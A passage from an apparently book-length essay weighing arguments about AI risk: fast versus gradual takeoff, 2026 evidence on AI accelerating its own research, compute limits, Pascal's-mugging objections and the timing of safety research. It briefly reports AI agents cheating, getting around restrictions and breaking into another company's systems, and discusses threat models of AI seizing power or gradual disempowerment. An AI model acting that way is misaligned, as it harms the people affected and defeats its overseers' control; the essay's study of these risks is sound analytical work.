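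The equation doesn't specify whose ability *A* measures. If *A* measures one company's AI, and nobody else benefits from its discoveries, a *k* above 1 produces a foom. If discoveries spread quickly, *A* measures the whole world's AI, and the same curve shows the whole economy accelerating together. Hanson and Yudkowsky were therefore arguing about both the value of *k* and how widely discoveries would spread.

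### Does improvement run out?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in a reply to Chalmers's paper on the singularity, doubted that any algorithm could keep improving without limit. For example, a program that sorts a million names by comparing them two at a time needs about 18.5 million comparisons on average, however it is written. Textbook methods already come close to that, so a superintelligence could hardly improve on them.

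Cunningham and colleagues describe how such limits could make an acceleration short-lived. Software running at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Progress can also stall when AI helps with only part of a job. Suppose training a model takes ten days, five for each of two processes. If AI makes one almost instantaneous but can't help with the other, training still takes five days.

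These limits rule out infinite growth, but the limit on intelligence as a whole could be far above human level. If a system stopped improving when it was a thousand times better than people at research, McDermott's argument would hold, but the system would still worry Yudkowsky.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than the average human. That would require rapid growth to continue for a long time, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

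- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- One slow part of a process can hold back the whole.
- Hardware runs into physical limits.
- Large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in what computers can do.

The economic record supports him on the first point. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *k* has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also estimated a *k* below 1 when they left out AI's contribution to research.

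That contribution makes AI different, since a better variety of wheat doesn't help to breed the next one. *k* is the sum of two effects, one from the existing stock of ideas and one from AI's work as a researcher. With illustrative values of 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, *k* is 0.7 and progress slows. If AI becomes a better researcher and the second effect rises to 0.7, *k* is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Thorstad's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that *k* was above 1 in the past, but a weaker guide to what happens once AI does much of the research.

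### Scoring the debate

The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* collects predictions from the e-book that later events could test. For each one, it compares how surprising the outcome would have been under each man's view.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, by a little |
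| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Is computing power central to progress? | No, algorithms matter much more | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Not with the right design | Yes | Contested |
| How many insights does human-level AI need? | About ten or fewer | A great many | Contested |

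Hanson expected serious AI projects to import the contents of Cyc, Doug Lenat's hand-written database of common sense, but none of the leading ones needed to. Brain emulation, which means running a detailed scan of a human brain on a computer, seemed as distant in 2023 as it had in 2008.

Hanson was most right about computing power. People usually date the deep learning boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose developers ran it on graphics chips to make it much larger. The computing power used in major training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. He was also right that designs would converge. Most leading systems came to use the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text.

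AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, became superhuman without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good design can do without centuries of human expertise. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to do this. Language models, which are far more general, fit Hanson's view better because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

The number of insights is harder to judge because the two men never said how to count them. The transformer looks like one big idea, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements.

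The essay concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though a reader could reasonably call it a draw or a clear win for him. Readers raised several objections:

- Companies usually train a new model from scratch. Two models can't easily swap what they know unless they started from the same copy, so the essay may have been too generous to Hanson on sharing.
- Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc suggests that he expected AI to need a great deal of hand-built knowledge. The success of large, general networks should have surprised him too.
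- Extra hardware would have done little for researchers in 2008 who didn't know what to run on it. The right algorithms might have helped them more.
- Many of the predictions were so vague that supporters of either man could claim success.

The objection about sharing matters least for the main dispute. Hanson's argument only required rivals to catch up, which they can do without AIs exchanging thoughts directly, by reading published research, hiring one another's staff and training their models on the output of better ones. A more serious problem is that the essay tested the two men's reasons rather than whether a foom would happen. Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens once AI can do AI research well, which it couldn't in 2023.

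### Is one company pulling away?

By 2026 it was easier to check whether growth was concentrated in one AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the scores of three leading models from the second half of the year: 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic equalled about seven weeks of progress. Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering.

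The lead didn't last. By October 23, Astra was tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top of the index.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best downloadable models scored about the same as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Cybersecurity is only one field, but it is important for safety, and the gap is similar to Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China.

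So far, AI progress looks much more like what Hanson predicted than what Yudkowsky predicted, but the question isn't settled. Companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so the real gap between them could be larger than public scores show. We would also expect a near-tie just before one AI suddenly outgrew the rest.

To see why, suppose that *t* is in years and that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, one month behind. The leader's advantage depends on *k*:

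| *k* | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 236% |

With *k* at 1.5, a lead that looked unimportant for a year makes the leader more than three times as capable as its rival eleven months later. The rival can then stay in the race only if it copies discoveries faster than the leader makes them. Copying would be harder if the leader used its best model privately and stopped publishing. The close race in 2026 is good evidence about who shares in *A* today, but how long the race stays close depends partly on *k*.

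### How much AI research does AI do?

The best public evidence about *k* comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how coding agents are changing the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which are estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

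OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't show only changes in the agents' ability. If researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they started handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. This unevenness limits how much AI speeds up research as a whole, because the work that AI can't do still takes as long as before.

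Researchers find the agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that spending had recently been growing at that rate. To keep the best agents, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. But these figures measure how much people use and value agents, not how much faster AI improves as a result.

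Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that. They multiply three quantities, and *k* is above 1 only if the product is above 1:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. How much a one-point rise in the ECI increases research effort. This is the quantity nobody has measured well.
3. How many ECI points better algorithms bring. Using the relationship between a model's score and its computing power, they put this at about 6.5.

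The product reaches 1 when the second quantity is about 0.15 (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1), so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made research at least 15% more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to compound growth of 9% per point. That puts the product at about 0.6, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

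This supports the skeptics for now, but the numbers are less certain than their precision implies. The calculation relies on a survey of people's impressions and on data about algorithms from 2024. It also averages over a period when AI's contribution was growing, so the latest figure could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called on companies to slow down voluntarily. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic had estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Even if such an AI arrives by then, *k* could still be below 1, because each improvement could be harder than the last when AI does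 all of the research.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might become very good at work that a computer can check, such as making training more efficient, while improving more slowly at everything else. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

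### Would computing power hold it back?

Yudkowsky's basement AI could improve itself by thinking, without buying anything. Today's AI companies have to run experiments, which take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra researchers could make up for a lack of computing power. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the main one, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, so a company with millions of AI researchers could keep accelerating its research on the chips it had. The other accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest AI systems, and it found that researchers and computing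 power were hardly substitutes at all. If a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a week, a million new researchers can help choose the experiments but can't increase the number it runs.

The data were too limited to choose between the two, and later work has not resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI could replace human researchers, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiments or training run short of computing power.

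Cunningham and colleagues add another reason chips could matter, which is that some better algorithms may help only at a large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, a model's capability is its training computing power *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of its algorithms. If *T* is 10, better algorithms help until their quality reaches 10 and capability reaches 100. After that, improving the algorithms further makes no difference until the company gets more chips.

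If computing power is the limit, self-improvement depends on the rest of the economy. A company needs factories to make its chips, power stations to run them and customers or investors to pay for them. That takes time, and other people can see it happening. At least 20 American data center projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Some of today's critics go further, arguing that institutions will determine how quickly AI has effects. Hanson's original argument, that no project can grow very far without the world around it, is stronger now than it was in 2008 because AI relies on chips.

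But the same connection can also speed up growth. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. The acceleration would be slower than a foom and would involve many companies.

### The renewed case for a sudden jump

In the 2025 essay *Foom and Doom*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes defends something close to Yudkowsky's original picture. He expects superintelligence to come from AI that learns roughly the way a human brain does, not from language models.

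His main evidence is the human brain. People built science, technology and the whole modern economy with brains much like those of their distant ancestors, and they had no more advanced species to copy from. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning method can produce all of this, and that researchers have yet to find it. Until they have nearly worked it out, the method may look like an unpromising research project. Once they have, reaching superintelligence might take little further research and far less computing power than companies now use for language models.

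If Byrnes is right, much of the evidence from 2026 is irrelevant. We can't infer much about a small group working on something else from a close race between companies that build language models, and a shortage of chips wouldn't slow an AI that needs few of them.

Byrnes expects little visible sign until shortly before the jump, so his argument is hard to test in advance. The history of AI gives some reason to doubt it. Neural networks were also an unfashionable idea loosely inspired by the brain, but they became powerful over a decade, as computing power grew and many people improved them, and rivals copied each advance. The brain's abilities also depend on hundreds of millions of years of evolution and on the many years each person spends learning from others. Still, the brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, so nobody can rule out a much more efficient method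 than the current one. AI agents that do research would make it more likely that somebody finds one.

### Is a gradual takeoff safe?

A slower takeoff would help because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, sudden jumps in ability leave less time to put safeguards in place. If several companies have systems of similar strength, people can also use some of them to check the others. Bostrom conceded that an AI with equally strong rivals might gain nothing by trying to seize power.

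Hanson objected to the idea of a sudden, local takeoff, but the argument for concern doesn't need one. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described a slower route, in which society gradually hands its decisions over to AI. Paul Christiano, who has long expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, also thinks people could lose control during one. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. They think that as AI replaces these, institutions could stop serving human interests even if no AI attempts a takeover.

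"Gradual" is also relative. Yudkowsky's foom would take weeks, so a two-year takeoff would count as a win for Hanson, but many governments need longer than that to pass and enforce a major law.

The sharing that Hanson correctly predicted creates its own risk. When companies use similar designs, data and training methods, a fault in one company's models is likely to appear in the others' models too. The fault can then affect most of the world's AI even if no single system gets ahead.

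## Was the worry a gamble on tiny probabilities?

Most of the objections so far are to claims about what advanced AI will be like. Other critics accept that AI might cause a catastrophe but think the chance is too small to act on, and that people take the risk seriously only because the stakes are so large. They usually compare the case for AI safety work to Pascal's wager, or to a newer puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

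### From the wager to the mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An infinite reward has infinite expected value at any probability above zero, so on this reasoning it hardly matters how unlikely God is. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists. Disbelief might then bring an infinite reward too, so the calculation no longer favors belief.

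Yudkowsky (2007) made the puzzle harder in *Pascal's Mugging* by removing the infinity. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The number in the threat is far larger, yet it takes only six symbols to write. This causes trouble for a common formal rule that assigns a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. As the description gets longer, the threatened harm can grow much faster than the probability falls.

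Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he couldn't explain what was wrong with the calculation, and he worried about an AI that would simply follow it. The puzzle began as a problem in designing safe AI and only later became an accusation against people who worried about AI.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He thinks there may be one chance in a thousand of getting that much back, but a much smaller chance of getting 2,000 times the money. The mugger then claims that he can grant any amount of happy life, and asks how likely it is that he would keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only now does the mugger name his offer, which is 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day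 to Pascal:

1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had assigned a probability a thousand times smaller, the mugger could have promised a thousand times more. As long as the probability stays fixed while the promise grows, a big enough promise will always make the expected gain larger than the value of the wallet.

### The charge against AI risk

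Holden Karnofsky was among the first to charge that the worry was a gamble on tiny probabilities. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he described meeting numerous people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. A year later, he reported that supporters of the Singularity Institute often told him it was a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success". He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging.

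The computer scientist Nick Szabo made a similar charge in 2012, warning against "Pascal's scams", movements that "ask you to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes" with enormous consequences. According to *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal’s Scams*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, he confirmed that he meant people who expect a singularity, including Robin Hanson. His objection was mainly about evidence. In a lottery, a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion is worth up to about $1 million to someone who doesn't mind risk. But Szabo argued that outside lotteries, a low probability nearly always comes from poor information. The true chance might be a thousand times smaller, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

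### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky had already proposed a way to allow for poor information. Suppose one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate built this preference into its beer ratings by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average, which was then 3.66. Under that rule, three reviews averaging 5 give a score of 3.97, while 200 averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

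An estimate of how much good an action will do has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of its error instead. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for him:

adjusted value = (*v* × *m* + *s* × *X*) ÷ (*s* + *v*)

Here *m* is the value you would expect from such an action before seeing the estimate, and *s* is the variance in value across such actions. *X* is the estimate, and *v* is the variance of its error. The formula averages *m* and *X*, giving *X* less weight the less reliable it is.

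Suppose *m* is 0 and *s* is 1, and somebody estimates that an action is worth 100, with an error variance of 100. The adjusted value is (100 × 0 + 1 × 100) ÷ (1 + 100), or about 0.99, so the adjustment removes about 99% of the claimed value. Other cases come out as follows:

| Claimed value (*X*) | Error variance (*v*) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
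| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

The last two rows follow Karnofsky's treatment of the mugging. He assumed that the estimate's typical error is as large as the estimate itself, which makes *v* equal to *X*². The adjusted value is then *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which gets smaller as the claim gets bigger, so a mugger gains nothing by promising more. Assuming that the claim is 99.99% likely to be wrong would not have this effect, because 0.01% of a large enough number is still large.

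The philosopher Toby Ord, who agreed that estimates need adjusting, replied in the comments that Karnofsky had used the wrong kind of prior for the mugging. The formula assumes that the values of actions follow a bell curve. With *m* at 0 and *s* at 1, a bell curve puts the chance that a given action is worth 100 at less than 1 in 10<sup>2000</sup>. Someone who starts with that prior has all but ruled out the claim before hearing any evidence. A prior that allowed for rare successes on the scale of eradicating smallpox would shrink the estimate much less.

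The formula also allows large claims to gain weight as evidence accumulates. Karnofsky gave more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis supported it. If four independent estimates all come to 100, each with an error variance of 100, the variance of their average is 25 and the adjusted value rises from 0.99 to about 3.8. In 2011 the case for AI risk was almost entirely theoretical. Since then, researchers have seen AI agents cheat, get around restrictions and break into another company's systems. These observations don't measure the chance of extinction, but they are a different kind of evidence, so by Karnofsky's own reasoning they should make the adjustment smaller.

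Karnofsky agreed with the title of one long reply to him, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. He thought his argument counted against a charity that relied on vast stakes and had no strong case that it could make a difference.

### Did anyone say the probability was tiny?

The main reply to the charge was that leading advocates of AI safety work didn't think the probability was tiny. Yudkowsky had described the mistake in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), using examples from physics and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Someone hears that a payoff would be huge, notices that the argument for pursuing it would work even if the probability were tiny, and concludes that the probability is tiny. This doesn't follow, because the size of a payoff is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

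By 2013 he was making the point in capital letters, in a thread called *Pascal’s Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. The thread discusses a talk that had multiplied four estimates:

- an 80% chance that people eventually build AI
- an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills everyone
- a 40% chance that people manage to build the safeguards
- a 30% chance that they manage it because of current work

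The product is just under 8%. Yudkowsky suspected that the first two figures had been picked to sound reasonable, but he pointed out that sane people start internet companies on odds like these. He also wrote that he did not take on long-term projects with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, and that he would disown any argument for his institute that relied on odds no better than that.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the Institute's most prominent figures rejected the "even if there's a tiny chance" argument, so the charge was fair to some of its supporters but not to its leaders. Large stakes still mattered to the leaders. In the same thread, Yudkowsky wrote that preventing extinction outweighs every other kind of philanthropy because of the value of "future galaxies". A person who rejects that ranking can still take the risk seriously, because a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people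 now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives, without counting future generations.

Societies also prepare for disasters much less likely than 1%. In the asteroid comparison described earlier, Sotala and Yampolskiy used a pessimistic figure of about 0.1% per century for an impact, and many of the models they cited imply 0.02% or less. The comparison is not exact, because they compared the chance of an impact with the chance that someone builds AGI, which might turn out to be harmless. But if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a century, a 0.2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe would be enough to match the pessimistic asteroid figure.

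### What probabilities do people give?

Surveys from before 2015 also show that not everyone thought the chance was tiny. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, respondents gave an average chance of 18% that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. The most-cited AI authors in the sample gave 8%.

| Who | When | Outcome | Probability |
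|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% (median) |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |

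Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and had them exchange arguments with specialists for months, but the two groups' views barely moved closer. They also disagreed about the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters put it at about 2% and the AI specialists at 12%. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, reported in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). He judged current models to be low-risk.

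All of these estimates have weak foundations. Scientists can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts from craters and the orbits of known objects, but they have no comparable record for AGI. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were resolved within a few years, which may not prepare them to forecast AI risk. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already think it is dangerous may be more likely to specialize in its risks. In AI Impacts' surveys, rewording a question about timing moved the answer by about 70 years.

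People may also choose a number for its effect. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he said he meant about ten percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent isn't remote if people may die of it. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had foreseen that reply, he would have said one percent, or whatever else would let him avoid the objection. Fermi's own team produced a chain reaction three years later.

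Weak evidence doesn't make a probability small, however. Szabo was right that skeptics don't have to disprove every invented frightening scenario. But if the evidence can't support a figure of 5%, it can't support one in a billion either, and a critic needs a probability about that small to compare AI risk with Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, is far larger.

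### The chance that one person makes the difference

The objection conflates the chance that AI causes a catastrophe with the chance that a particular person's money or work prevents it. The second can be tiny even when the first is large.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and that a $10 billion research program would cut it to 4%. If every dollar contributes equally, a donor who gives $1,000 pays for one ten-millionth of the program and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. That sounds like a number from Bostrom's dialogue, but ten million such donations would lower the risk by a full percentage point. By contrast, if ten million people each gave a wallet to Bostrom's mugger, and their chances were independent, the chance that even one of them got anything back would still be only about one in a billion.

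EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this with voting. Somebody is certain to win an election, but one voter in a large country may have less than one chance in ten million of deciding who wins. Few people think this makes voting a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky made the same point about money in the 2013 thread. Any large effort that either succeeds or fails will give each extra dollar "a very tiny slice of probability". He thought the comparison with Pascal would be fair only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working.

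His critic in the thread answered that a donor is backing one organization, not a share of humanity's whole effort, and so has to believe that humanity might survive with that organization and die without it. The critic thought nobody could put the probability of that at 30%. A commenter in the thread on Szabo compared the situation to a basket in which all the good-looking eggs turn out to be rotten and one rotten-looking egg turns out to be fresh.

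Karnofsky also thought there was a better than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. If the Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, he expected it to increase the risk, because he thought its approach to building AI was more dangerous than ordinary software development. This resembles the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe is no reason to donate if the donation is at least as likely to help cause one.

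This is a better objection than the comparison with Pascal's mugging, and it applies however large the danger is. It has stayed relevant, since OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety as a reason for their founding and now compete to build more powerful models. But it is an objection only to particular plans. In 2012, Karnofsky, who later changed his mind about AI risk, called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a "relatively high-potential cause." He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside until a better organization came along.

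### Is it ever rational to ignore a tiny chance?

Philosophers have not agreed on what is wrong with paying the mugger. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic from the problem. Its mugger, a man in a pub who wants a pint, appeals only to plausible facts about how long humanity's future could be and to the minuscule chance that an everyday action might affect it. Someone who refused Bostrom's mugger because magic is absurd needs another reason to refuse this one.

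The obvious solution, ignoring any probability below some cutoff, gives different answers depending on how people divide up the risk. A danger with a 1 in 100 chance of striking this century has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance in any given minute. With a cutoff of one in a billion, a person could ignore the danger every minute for a hundred years. People also act on quite small chances without feeling exploited. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that they routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks.

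Another approach is to admit that one's own calculations may be wrong. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. This resembles Karnofsky's adjustment, since both treat an astonishing result partly as a sign of error.

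Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* why no solution is comfortable. Suppose you are certain to get one extra year of happy life, and someone offers to multiply the reward by ten in exchange for cutting your chance of getting it by 1%. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,000 such trades, the reward is unimaginably large and your chance of getting it is about 1 in 500 million. To avoid ending up with that gamble, you have to refuse one of the trades, even though it offers ten times as much for almost the same chance. The only alternative is to accept that each gamble can be better than the one before it while the last is no better than the first.

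A government deciding how to respond to a 1% or 5% risk doesn't have to solve this paradox, because those probabilities aren't tiny. A single donor comes closer to facing it, but any rule for ignoring tiny chances has to account for how they add up across donors. If each of the ten million donors in the earlier example decided that a one-in-a-billion reduction was too small to matter, nobody would pay for the research and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 5%.

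## Was it too early for safety research?

A person can think the chance of catastrophe is well above 1% and still think that nobody can usefully work on it yet. The strongest form of this objection is that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work. On this view, early researchers will waste their effort on the wrong problems, and later researchers will choose better ones because they can study the real machine.

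Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the objection that safety research was premature in early 2015. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said either might matter in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. The Future of Life Institute reports that he later replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri in the comparison, at a symposium that also had a panel on research priorities for beneficial AI.

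Overpopulation on Mars would build up slowly, and settlers could see it coming. Stuart Russell later compared AI development instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. Settlers would need air on the day they land, so somebody would have to work on it before then.

### Can anyone secure an unknown machine?

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He rejected the view, which he attributed to the Institute, that anyone who built advanced AGI without a design they could prove safe would very probably cause human extinction. He had three doubts about such proofs:

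- They would depend on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise.
- Nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise mathematical goal.
- A general intelligence that runs on realistic hardware would probably be somewhat unpredictable.

In the full post, which the think tank IEET republished, Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. Researchers could then develop a theory from the results, and humanity could decide together what to do next.

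Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, argued in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) that an intelligent system's goals change as it adapts to experience. No designer can fix those goals in advance, just as parents can't arrange to have a baby who will never commit a crime. The system's safety would therefore depend mainly on its education, and people would have to learn how to educate AGIs by working with "baby AGIs".

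Muehlhauser replied that an AGI would have reasons to protect its final goals from change, and that some problems didn't depend on its design. For example, people could study what humans want before anyone knew how to build a machine with the same goals. A more damaging objection came from a reader of the dialogue, who argued that if building an AGI is like raising a child, but with much less certainty about the result, that is a reason to slow down. Wang's argument counts against early safety research, but it doesn't justify continuing the rest of AI research.

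Karnofsky told Jaan Tallinn in 2011 that safety work seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use", according to both men. Dario Amodei, who joined the call, suspected that the Institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply at all to what happened. He thought Google or Facebook might soon change people's ideas about intelligent systems, and Google published the transformer six years later.

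### Was attention too scarce?

Even harmless research can take attention from something better. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticized writers who start by supposing that some improbable technology might arrive and end by demanding that people prepare for it now. Nordmann mainly criticized predictions about human enhancement and nanotechnology, but machine intelligence was one of his examples. He accepted that warnings about rising seas were different, because they make people ask whether present trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them. By that standard, it was reasonable to study whether AI systems were becoming dangerous, but not to plan in detail for life after superintelligence.

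In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) thought the alarm distracted people from a more pressing problem. In a passage that Bownds (2015) quotes, he warned that people were about to give up control to machines that can't think, through a series of steps that each make "good local sense". This resembles the slower route to catastrophe that Sotala and Yampolskiy described, so Dennett was partly asking for a different kind of work on AI risk.

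Speculation also sometimes helps with present problems. In a 2013 meeting (transcript in MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky recalled helping Bostrom with a book chapter on machine ethics. They imagined a bank whose neural network was barred from using race but still rejected Black applicants, because it used information correlated with race. Yudkowsky said he had thought the example was far-fetched, but that something very like it then happened.

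### The case for starting early

Advocates of early work had three main replies. One was that some problems might take decades to solve. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that nobody knew which sciences safe AGI would need or how far those sciences had to advance. Just teaching a machine human values might require economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AI researchers.

Another argument for starting early was that the work could show which designs to avoid. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser compared AGI to autopilot software, which engineers build differently from the start because they need guarantees about its behavior. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge of machine learning" and other methods, which would be hard to make safe afterward. His forecast was fairly good, but companies took that route despite his warning.

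The third reply was that a research field takes time to grow. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), tried to weigh this against the case for waiting. He agreed with the skeptics that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends a decade on a specific problem may find that it was the wrong problem, that others would have solved it anyway, or that later tools make it easy. But he listed four reasons to do some work early:

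- **Course setting.** A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens.
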